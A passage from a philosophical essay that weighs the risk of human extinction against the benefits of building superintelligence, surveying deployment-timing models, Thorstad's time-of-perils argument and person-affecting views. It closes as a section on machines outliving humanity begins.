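This follows from the break-even formula because survival has almost the same value on both paths. If the cautious path means building superintelligence later, S and G both include nearly all of a very long future, so the difference between them is tiny compared with the difference between either one and extinction. The break-even risk is then almost exactly q, and the only remaining argument for the risky path is that it makes extinction less likely overall. q has to cover everything that could go wrong on the cautious path, including the danger of building superintelligence later.

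The result is very different if the cautious path means never building superintelligence. Suppose humanity would then stay on Earth and have 10¹⁶ further lives, but would settle other stars and have a million times as many if it built superintelligence successfully. Without background risk, the break-even risk is 99.9999 percent. Never leaving the planet might itself count as an existential catastrophe. So on the total view, enormous risks can be worth taking when they are the only way to a much larger future. But if humanity could wait and still reach that future, this argument gives no reason to take the risk now.

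### State risk and transition risk

Whether waiting makes extinction more or less likely depends on the kind of danger. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war between hostile powers, comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it accumulates with time. Transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, and we run it once. A leaking ship outside a harbour that it can enter only through a narrow, rocky channel faces a state risk from the leak and a transition risk from the channel. Waiting until morning would make the channel safer to navigate, but the ship would take on more water overnight.

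Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligence applies this idea to the survival of humanity. Let B(t) be the probability that humanity survives until year t without superintelligence, and r(t) the probability that deploying superintelligence in year t causes extinction. Deployment is assumed to end the background danger if it succeeds. The overall chance of success is then

B(t) × (1 − r(t)).

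Waiting lowers B, because something else may destroy humanity in the meantime. It raises 1 − r if people use the time to make deployment safer. As long as 1 − r grows by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard h takes away from B, humanity should wait. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = h.

If the deployment risk falls exponentially at a rate of λ a year, this happens when r = h/(h + λ), which is also the largest deployment risk that humanity should accept.

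| Background hazard per year | Deployment risk falls 10% a year | Deployment risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |

Suppose deployment today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, that risk falls by 10 percent a year, and other causes carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. Humanity should then wait about 30 years, until the deployment risk is down to 1 percent. Other causes have about a 3 percent chance of destroying humanity during the wait, so the total risk is about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for deploying at once.

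The model suits the total view because it maximises the chance of reaching a good long-term future and ignores welfare during the wait. Its results are sensitive to its inputs. If safety research can't make progress without access to more dangerous systems, a pause will slow the fall in r, and the acceptable risk goes up. If a successful superintelligence leaves some of the background danger in place, deploying it brings less benefit, and the acceptable risk goes down.

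Safety research can do harm in this model. Suppose a government faces a 1 percent annual chance of being destroyed by its rivals, so it would deploy at any risk below 9.1 percent. If somebody then publishes a technique that cuts the deployment risk from 12 percent to 8 percent, the government deploys immediately, although humanity as a whole would have done much better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

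The background hazard is hard to estimate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) sets the present hazard from human activity at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure used by the economist Nicholas Stern. It also cites an estimate that natural causes add less than one in 870,000 a year. If natural causes were the only background danger and the deployment risk fell by 10 percent a year, humanity should accept a deployment risk of at most about one in 87,000.

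### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

State risk is also an argument for speeding up technology in general. Suppose humanity has invented a weapon but not yet a defence against it, and faces a 0.1 percent annual chance of catastrophe until the defence exists. If the defence takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If research goes twice as fast and the defence takes 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9 percent.

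Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this. In their first model, the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology, and faster progress means spending less time at each level. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, faster progress lowers the total risk, even if the hazard rises at first because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. If the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, a catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. A permanent halt guarantees catastrophe, because humanity faces the same hazard for ever. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again.

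In their second model, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls as society grows richer. A rich society gains little from consuming more and has a lot to lose, so it spends a growing share of its resources on safety. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists have found between income and pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. It also makes the future more valuable, which gives people a reason to be more careful now.

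This depends on whether the hazard can be lowered by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. It also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, which the model measures with a number γ. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. (When γ is exactly 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being.) If γ is lower, catastrophe is certain even under the best policy, and faster growth can bring it sooner. In an early version of the paper, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may also be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increases the risk and the returns to research diminish quickly.

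In their main example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year now and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

The harder problem with applying the argument to superintelligence is that it assumes everything speeds up together. Speeding up dangerous technologies without speeding up the policies and tools that control them can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one. Superintelligence may also pose mainly a transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology. If that risk is fixed for each technology, developing it earlier only changes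 when the danger comes, and stopping before the most dangerous technologies would be safer. If rushing raises the risk, faster development makes a catastrophe more likely.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes humanity both richer and safer. This conclusion concerns technology as a whole, so someone could accept it and still want one especially dangerous technology to come later.

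### Thorstad's objection and the time of perils

Bostrom's comparison of risk with delay assumes that a civilization that survives the present danger will probably last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts the total view for the sake of argument, and he agrees that the risk of extinction is high. But he argues that if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last much longer anyway, so surviving this century is worth far less than Bostrom estimates.

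In his simplest model, every century humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is the sum of v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ..., which equals v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything after it. The benefit is fr × v/r = fv, so r cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century. At a constant risk of 20 percent, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth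 about five years of human life at its present value, far less than ten million years.

Thorstad also considers futures that get better over time. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when r, the risk per century, is 20 percent, and almost 50,000 times when r is 0.2 percent. So the more pessimistic someone is about every century, the less reason they have to protect this one. If every century has equal value, even a permanent reduction in risk adds little unless it is very large. Cutting every century's risk by 10 percent, from 20 percent to 18 percent, is worth about 0.56 of a century.

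The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" between inventing technologies that could destroy them and learning to control those technologies. Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of reducing risk. The table gives that value, in centuries like this one, for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 percent a century until the danger ends.

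| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Surviving this century is extremely valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. He says that those who hope humanity will grow wiser don't explain how that would reduce the risk so much. Settling space would protect us from asteroids, but a superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too.

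He regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises two difficulties for Aschenbrenner's early version. First, it treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Second, it assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which the hazard depends directly on technology, withstands his criticism. But their main results still rely on a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, so the second difficulty remains.

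Someone who isn't sure whether the danger is temporary can still give surviving this century a high value. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it never falls. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, almost all of it from the optimistic case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about Stern's 0.1 percent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01 percent it would last 10,000. If we find the two equally credible, the average is 5,500, much closer to what the optimist expects than a simple average of the two rates would suggest. (With very small probabilities of enormous futures, this kind of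 reasoning leads to the problem of fanaticism.)

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, which is what many supporters of superintelligence hope for. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century without superintelligence, but falls permanently to 0.1 percent if humanity builds it and survives. The expected future is then 4 centuries in the first case and 999 in the second. If humanity had to build superintelligence now or never, then on the total view, building it would be worth an extinction risk of up to 99.6 percent. But if humanity could wait a century and then build at a risk of 5 percent, its chance of surviving both the wait and the build would be 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. Building now would be better only if the risk were below about 24 percent.

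### Critical levels, averages and the repugnant conclusion

The critical-level view and the average view are alternatives to the total view for counting future people. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some positive level, so adding a life worth living can make the world worse. On the average view, an outcome is better if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher.

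Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 20, and another 900 billion could follow. To set aside early deaths, suppose that extinction would happen because everyone freely decided not to have children, and that this would not change their own well-being. Assume a critical level of 10.

| Well-being of each future person | Total view: change from extinction | Critical-level view: change from extinction | Average view: average if humanity continues (20 if it doesn't) |
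|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +45,000 billion | +36,000 billion | 47 |
| 15 | +13,500 billion | +4,500 billion | 15.5 |
| 5 | +4,500 billion | −4,500 billion | 6.5 |

Survival is better on all three views if future people will be very well off. If their well-being will be 15, extinction is better on the average view, even though all their lives would be worth living. If it will be 5, extinction is better on both the average and critical-level views.

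The choice of view also affects how much risk is acceptable. Suppose future people would have a well-being of 30 on the cautious path and 50 on the risky one, with no background risk. The break-even risk is 40 percent on the total view, 50 percent on the critical-level view and 67 percent on the average view. It is higher on the last two because survival on the cautious path is worth less, so extinction would be a smaller loss. The size of the future also matters little on the average view, whereas it strongly favors patience on the total view. If the number of future people with a well-being of 50 increases from 900 billion to 10¹⁶, the average rises only from 47 to almost exactly 50.

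Many philosophers are drawn to these alternatives because of the main objection to the total view, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, each at a well-being of 100, have a total well-being of 1,000 billion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each at a well-being of 1, have a total of 2,000 billion, so the total view ranks their world higher. The view implies that however good the first world is, a large enough population with barely good lives would be better, which Parfit found very hard to accept.

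Defenders of the total view reply that the alternatives have worse implications. On the critical-level view in the example, adding 100 people with a well-being of 5 lowers the value of the world by 500, while adding one person in agony, at −50, lowers it by 60. The view therefore implies that it's better to create the person in agony than 100 people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion. The average view has the same problem, and it also implies that adding people who suffer slightly less would improve a world where everyone is suffering terribly. Defenders of the total view add that nobody can really imagine two trillion lives, so our reaction to the repugnant conclusion may not be reliable.

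I don't think the repugnant conclusion settles much about extinction, because it concerns the choice between a smaller population with wonderful lives and an enormous one with barely good lives.

Parfit compares a future with people in it to a future without them. Someone can think the first is far better if its people flourish, and still deny that larger numbers can always make up for a lower quality of life. Parfit himself rejected the repugnant conclusion but still thought that the death of the last 1 percent would be a greater loss than the death of the other 99 percent.

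## Extinction if creating happy people has no value in itself

The total, average and critical-level views all count the well-being of people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Many people think this is a mistake, because someone who never exists can't miss anything. Narveson was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". If he was right, the 10¹⁶ or more lives that could follow ours give us no reason to prevent extinction, and the case against a risky path needs other grounds.

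### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer compares two cases. Jane steps in front of a bus and dies instantly, losing 80 years of good life. Lucy never exists, but would have had 80 good years if a certain couple had conceived a child on a certain night. Jane's death is clearly worse for her than living on. People disagree about whether never existing is worse for Lucy than living.

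Those who think existing can be better for someone than never existing often start from the idea that people with good lives have reason to be glad they exist. Pummer calls this view comparativism, though "existence comparativism" is clearer because philosophers also use "comparativism" for a different view. Non-comparativists reply that we can't compare how a person fares in two outcomes unless she exists in both. They argue that if existing were better for her than never existing, never existing would be worse for her, but if she never existed, there would be nobody for it to be worse for.

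Pummer defends existence comparativism with an argument about borderline cases. Suppose that being a person consists in having some property, such as a psychological capacity, to a sufficient degree. Imagine two things that are each destroyed after one second but would otherwise have had 80 years of good life. The first has just enough of the property to be a person, and the second has slightly too little. If death is bad because of the good life it takes away, the first has suffered an enormous loss. Non-comparativists must say that the destruction of the second was no loss to anyone, although the two were almost exactly alike. The gap between the cases becomes much larger if each would have lived for 1,080 years.

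Pummer finds it hard to believe that such a slight difference could matter so much. Treating the boundary as vague doesn't solve the problem, because a slight difference could still make it indeterminate whether a person exists. The premise about death is the easiest to resist. A being with hardly any mental life has hardly any connection to the adult it would become, so we might think its death is a much smaller loss than Jane's. That would narrow the gap, though a long enough life could widen it again.

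This dispute doesn't settle whether extinction would be a loss. Melinda Roberts accepts that never existing can be worse for someone, but denies that this matters morally. Parfit and Broome reject existence comparativism, but both allow that a world with more happy people can be better even if it isn't better for any of them. A non-comparativist can conclude that the absence of happy people makes nothing worse only by adding the principle that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody.

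Weaker views that only give priority to people who will exist anyway have much the same implications for extinction as the total view. If a future life counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, 10¹⁶ future lives would still count for more than a thousand times as much as everyone now alive.

### Whose welfare counts

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley sorts person-affecting views by which people they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare doesn't count in the usual way. The table shows what four of these views imply about three ways humanity could end.

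| View | Whose welfare it leaves out | A disaster kills everyone today | Everyone freely stops having children | A disaster kills everyone in 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who don't exist yet | All the deaths count | No loss of future happiness counts | Almost no deaths count |
| Actualism | People who never actually exist | All the deaths count | No loss of future happiness counts, if it happens | All the deaths count, if it happens |
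| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on our choice | All the deaths count | No loss of future happiness counts | Only the deaths of people who would exist whatever we chose count |
| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two outcomes we compare | All the deaths count | No loss of future happiness counts | Only the deaths of people who exist in both outcomes count |

The last column matters for any policy whose dangers are far in the future. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that after a hundred years or so, different policy decisions will probably have led to entirely different sets of people. So when we choose between policies today, necessitarianism and comparativism, as usually understood, leave out almost everyone who might die in 2200.

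Actualism has a different problem, because who counts depends on what we do. Future children's happiness counts only if humanity carries on and they come to exist. If having children makes people now alive somewhat worse off, a strong form of actualism can imply that we were obliged to have them if we did and obliged not to if we didn't, which doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

Necessitarianism and comparativism differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a generation can leave the same children a clean planet or a polluted one. The children exist either way, so both views count their welfare. If the generation could also have no children, their existence would depend on its choice. Necessitarianism would then no longer count their welfare, even when comparing the two planets, but comparativism still would.

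Thornley describes a fifth family, harm-minimisation views, which measure harm by how far someone's life falls short of the best life they could have had. On these views, nobody is harmed in an outcome where they don't exist.

Most defenders of these views still count miserable lives, even those of extra people. They disagree about whether we may create happy people when doing so makes others worse off or also creates miserable lives. On very hard views, it is wrong to create happy people if anyone who exists anyway is worse off as a result, or if even one miserable life comes with them. Hard views allow some miserable lives if the happy ones are good enough, but no harm to people who exist anyway. Soft views allow both. None of these views normally requires us to create happy people. On a very hard view, then, a single miserable life among future billions would make it wrong to continue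 the species, unless stopping would harm people now alive.

Suppose we could raise the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives by making all our own lives barely worth living. The total view would require this if the chance rose by about 8 in 100 million. (Thornley gives a figure ten times higher, but eight billion divided by 10¹⁷ is 0.00000008.) On hard views, the sacrifice would be wrong even if it were certain to work. Many people will find that attractive, but hard views also have a strange implication when the sacrifice is trivial. If we will all have wonderful lives, and humanity will end with us unless somebody scratches a finger and feels a little pain, hard views imply that the person must not do it.

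Thornley's main objection uses an imaginary operation. Without it, Anna will have a life with a well-being of 80. If she has it, her life will have a well-being of 70 before surgeons divide her brain and put each half in a copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will each have a well-being of 100. If they count as extra people, a hard view implies that we must not operate. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would in effect go on to a wonderful further life, and it is hard to see how Righty's existence could make her worse off.

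If Lefty and Righty don't count as extra, the problems of the total view return. In a species that reproduced by splitting, the present generation would have to give up nearly everything for a tiny chance of a vast number of later splits. One reply is that this wouldn't be a sacrifice, because the people who gave things up would also be the ones who might benefit. Thornley offers no further argument against this reply and says only that it gives little comfort. Anyone drawn to person-affecting views will probably find it decisive, because those views are about who loses and who gains.

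### Choices that change who exists

Suppose we can create either Amy, with a well-being of 1, or Bobby, with a well-being of 100. Creating Bobby seems clearly better. But it isn't better for Amy, who wouldn't exist, and if existence can't be better for someone than non-existence, it isn't better for Bobby either. This is Parfit's non-identity problem. It affects nearly every decision about the distant future, because a policy that ruins the world of 2200 will also change who lives in it, and those people wouldn't have had better lives without the policy because they wouldn't have existed.

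Narrow person-affecting views accept that we may create Amy. David Boonin defends this conclusion. Risberg's *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* shows that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life wasn't worth living when we could have created someone with a good life instead.

Wide views require us to create Bobby rather than Amy. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a wide view that pairs people in one outcome with people in the other, even if they are different people. Amy and Bobby then count as counterparts, and Bobby's outcome is better. This helps us compare two futures that both contain people, but it helps much less with extinction, because if humanity dies out there are no later people to pair with those who would otherwise have lived.

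In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that both kinds of view fail. The argument against narrow views adds a third option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

Option 1 is to create Amy with a well-being of 1, option 2 is to create Bobby with a well-being of 100, and option 3 is to create both with a well-being of 10. On a narrow view, options 1 and 2 are both permissible when they are the only ones. If option 1 is still permissible when we add option 3, we may create Amy at 1 when we could have created her at 10 along with another person who has a good life. If option 3 is permissible, we may cut Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 just to create Amy with a mediocre life. If only option 2 is permissible, adding option 3 makes it wrong to take option 1, even though option 3 is itself wrong.

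The best reply for defenders of narrow views is to accept that only option 2 is permissible, because only option 2 leaves nobody with a complaint. In option 1, Amy can complain that option 3 would have been better for her, and in option 3, Bobby can complain about missing out on option 2. Thornley answers that switching to option 2 does nothing for Amy, since she then doesn't exist. The reply also rules out too much. Parents of twins can always make one twin slightly better off by giving that child a little more attention, so one or other twin will always have a complaint, and the only way to avoid complaints is to have no twins. Similarly, almost any future generation will include somebody who could have been slightly better off, so avoiding complaints would require us to stop having children.

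Thornley's case against wide views involves two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right one prevents the creation of Bobby at level 100. If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither, and on a wide view it is wrong to pull both. Now suppose the levers are separate and we come to the left one first. If it is still wrong to pull both, and pulling the left one was fine, then pulling the right one must be wrong. If our duty doesn't depend on what we did earlier, pulling the right one must be wrong even if we never pulled the left. We would then have to create Bobby, which person-affecting views deny.

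A defender of wide views can say that our duty depends on the earlier choice, because we should judge the two pulls as a single plan. But then whether a couple may decline to have a happy child could depend on how happy their previous child is. Past choices often create duties, as when we make a promise, but usually because someone would have a grievance if we didn't fulfil them. Nobody has a grievance here, because Amy already exists whatever we do next, and Bobby's life would be the same with or without her.

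Thornley suggests that governments should therefore do more to prevent extinction. The dilemma doesn't establish how much future happiness counts, so this conclusion also depends on how much value we give future lives. But even a small weight could be enough, as in the example where future lives were weighted at a thousandth.

### What "neutral" could mean

Someone might reject the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and still accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. This view includes neutrality, the principle that adding a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome argued against neutrality, and Mogensen sets out the argument with very small populations. The numbers are lifetime well-being, and a dash means the person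 never exists.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

If "neutral" means that adding Beom-seok leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then B and C are both exactly as good as A, and so exactly as good as each other. But B and C contain the same two people, and C is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea. If we make the modest assumption that this makes C better than B, we get a contradiction.

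Defenders of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that A is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as B or C. A good novel and a good holiday might be related in the same way. A slightly better holiday would be better than the original holiday but still not better than the novel.

This has odd consequences of its own:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | – |
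| E | 5 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 4 |

F is better than E, because the same people exist in both and F has more well-being and more equality. By neutrality, E isn't worse than D. So F can't be worse than D, since otherwise E, which is worse than F, would be worse than D too. Yet F differs from D only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok has a happy life, and adding a happy life is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the neutral change cancels the bad one.

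He finds it compelling that a bad change and a neutral one add up to a bad one, so he rejects neutrality. He also argues that greedy neutrality loses what made neutrality attractive, the hope that we could ignore changes in population when deciding what to do. Other philosophers keep neutrality and reject the rule about adding changes together.

Frick tries to avoid the result by making the ranking of outcomes depend on which options are available. On his later view, D is better than F when they are the only two options, but E becomes worse than D when F is also available, because choosing E would then be unjust to Beom-seok. Mogensen objects that these outcomes could come about without anybody choosing them, and then there would be no options for the ranking to depend on.

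### Does the procreation asymmetry favour extinction?

Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry makes extinction look better than survival. He imagined the last people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions who could follow them, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery counts against creating future generations, while the happiness of everyone else doesn't count in favor, so it would be better to let humanity die out.

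This assumes that a bad change and a neutral one add up to a bad one, which anyone who accepts neutrality has reason to deny. Mogensen uses a modified case, due to Tomi Francis, to show that the conclusion doesn't follow:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | – | – |
| I | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 5 | −1 | 5 |

J is plausibly better than I, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. By neutrality, H isn't better than I. So H isn't better than J, even though J adds a life that isn't worth living.

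The same reasoning works for large populations. Suppose ten billion people could follow the last generation, 99 percent with a well-being of 50 and 1 percent with −50. If all ten billion had a well-being of 1 instead, by neutrality that future wouldn't be worse than extinction. The mixed future has a total well-being of 490 billion, and the uniform one has 10 billion. If we rank outcomes containing the same people by their total well-being, the mixed future is better than the uniform one, so it isn't worse than extinction either. Someone who gives much more weight to misery than to happiness might rank the two futures the other way round, and the argument would then fail. It also can't show that a future in which most lives are terrible is no worse than extinction.

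Greedy neutrality doesn't show that survival would be better, though. It can cancel good changes too:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | – |
| L | 6 | 1 |
| M | 5 | 5 |

By neutrality, M isn't better than K. But M is better than L, so L can't be better than K either, even though Afryea is better off in L than in K and Beom-seok has a life worth living. Similarly, even if humanity's survival brings some other good, the addition of billions of happy people could stop that good from making survival better than extinction.

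The problem extends to gambles that benefit people now alive. Going from F to D helps Afryea but removes Beom-seok's happy life, and it isn't an improvement. Similarly, a risky path offers present people a gain but also makes it more likely that later people never live. If neutrality works the same way for gambles, the gain need not make the risky path better, however much it outweighs the danger to present people. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to extend person-affecting views to risk. But simply giving future people a value of zero treats worlds with and without them as equally good, which is the reading that led to the contradiction.

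### How much would survival have to be worth?

Extinction may be bad for reasons that don't depend on how happy future people would be. Suppose such a reason adds a value V to humanity's survival on either path, measured in years of good life for each person now alive. With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years and no background risk, the break-even risk is then 1,360/(1,400 + V).

| Additional value of survival (V), in years per living person | Break-even risk |
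|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% |
| 40 | 94.4% |
| 1,400 | 48.6% |
| 12,200 | 10% |
| 134,600 | 1% |

The table sets the value of future happiness at zero and ignores the chance that greedy neutrality will cancel V, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. Still, it shows how large the additional value must be to rule out a serious risk when success would give people now alive such long lives.

### Projects that need later generations

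The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that we will live to an ordinary age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. We would lose no years of life, yet he thinks much of what we do would seem pointless. Few people would start a century-long search for a cancer cure, for example. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that our own survival matters less to us than humanity's in the specific sense that the end of humanity would do more to undermine our ability to value anything else than our own deaths would.

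James Lenman compares the loss from human extinction to that of someone who planned to have children and then discovers that they can't. Many of our projects depend on later people to continue them, and extinction would cut those projects short. These are losses to people who already exist, so a person-affecting view can count them.

Lenman also notes that some generation must be last, so it isn't obvious that the date matters from an impersonal standpoint. Handfield replies that delaying extinction always helps the generation that would otherwise have been last. The people who are last instead have no corresponding complaint, because without the delay they wouldn't have existed. He concludes that this reason for delay is strongest for people living near the end of humanity and much weaker for those who lived long before. For example, if philosophers gave up their subject soon after our deaths,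 that would threaten our philosophical projects far more than Plato's.

Even if losing our projects is as bad for each of us as losing our remaining 40 years of life, the break-even risk is still 94 percent. A sudden disaster would also spare people the years of despair that make Scheffler's example powerful, though it would leave their projects unfinished.

Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argue that we would wrong earlier generations by letting humanity end, because their great sacrifices for those who came after them would become worthless. This reason seems to permit a great deal of risk. Even if extinction took the equivalent of ten good years from each of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived, V would be only 125 years for each person now alive, and the break-even risk would be 89 percent.

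### Wrongs to people now alive

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatize them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because each gives some particular person grounds for objecting. People who never exist can't object to anything, and neither can civilization, since it isn't a person.

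On this view, killing everyone would be terribly wrong, but it may not be wrong at all for humanity to die out peacefully because people stop having children. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* similarly argues that moral philosophers have not found a promising explanation of why extinction would be wrong.

Contractualists compare individuals' objections instead of adding up years of life, so they can't read the acceptable risk directly from the table. A healthy 20-year-old might object to a 50 percent risk of immediate death even if the average person would gain, while a dying 80-year-old might object just as strongly to waiting. Someone who cares only about harms to existing people therefore can't assume that their view favors caution, and may have to accept a very high risk if the gains go to the same people who face the danger.

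### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He compares humanity to great works of art and wonders of nature. Its value comes from our unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and the right response to something with such value includes wanting it to last. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue for a long time but see no need to fit as many people as possible onto the planet.

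Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just survive, and he allows that terrible future lives could outweigh or cancel our reason to preserve it. This gives his view an advantage over one that only adds up happiness. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet only missing out on the utopia seems terrible. Frick still has to say what needs to survive. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer.

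He also doesn't say how great humanity's value is, and Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that this is a serious problem. Most of us would agree that an endless future in which every life is barely worth living is better than extinction. Suppose we then make the lives slightly worse, one at a time, until every life is not quite worth living. Frick would presumably say that this last future is worse than extinction, so the verdict must change somewhere along the way.

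If only welfare matters, survival stops being better than extinction at the point where the good and bad lives balance. If humanity's survival also has value of its own, the future should remain better than extinction at least slightly past that point. If survival stops being better as soon as total welfare becomes negative, humanity's value is no more than the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living. If the change comes later, Fanciullo sees no principled reason for choosing one point over another. Saying that survival and extinction are only roughly equal over some range doesn't help, because that range has to end somewhere too.

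This isn't a very convincing argument against humanity having any value of its own. We think keeping a promise is worth some inconvenience but not an unlimited amount, and though nobody can name the exact limit, we don't conclude that promises count for nothing. Fanciullo's question is much harder to avoid when we have to choose how much risk to take. Someone who can't say whether humanity's final value is closer to 1,400 years per person or 134,600 can't say whether the acceptable risk is closer to 49 percent or 1 percent.

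### Conservatism about what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Someone with this attitude wouldn't destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Cohen thought the attitude was incompatible with always bringing about the best outcome. Mogensen disagrees, since we could count an outcome as better partly because valuable things last longer in it. That would give conservatives a reason to include humanity's survival in V.

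The bias also makes us more reluctant to risk what we have for something better. Suppose a conservative counts improvements over the cautious path at a tenth of their size but counts losses in full. The break-even risk then falls from 97 to 77 percent if V is 0, and from 49 to about 9 percent if V is 1,400. So even a strong bias leaves a very high risk acceptable unless humanity's survival also has considerable value of its own.

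Mogensen doubts that humanity is a suitable object for this attitude. Cohen wanted to preserve things that are valuable on the whole, which excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good features. Humanity has remarkable abilities, but also a capacity for profound evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, humanity had lost its claim to special worth, and that its end would no longer be a special tragedy. Even if we reject Nozick's view, conservatism may not favour survival when the future holds more suffering than happiness, because a species that would cause so much suffering probably isn't valuable on the whole in Cohen's sense.

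Conservatives also have to consider what humanity does to other valuable things. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could reach a comparable scale within about three centuries. New species will eventually evolve, as they did after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but they would do little to make up for the loss, because a conservative wants to keep the species and ecosystems that exist now. Humanity's survival may be the main threat to those species and ecosystems.

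## Human extinction when machines survive

An asteroid that killed every complex organism on Earth would end civilisation for good, whereas a superintelligence that killed every human might carry on doing science and settle other stars. Either disaster would kill eight billion people and end the human species. But on the total view the two could differ enormously in value, because that view counts well-being whoever has it, and machines may be able to have some.

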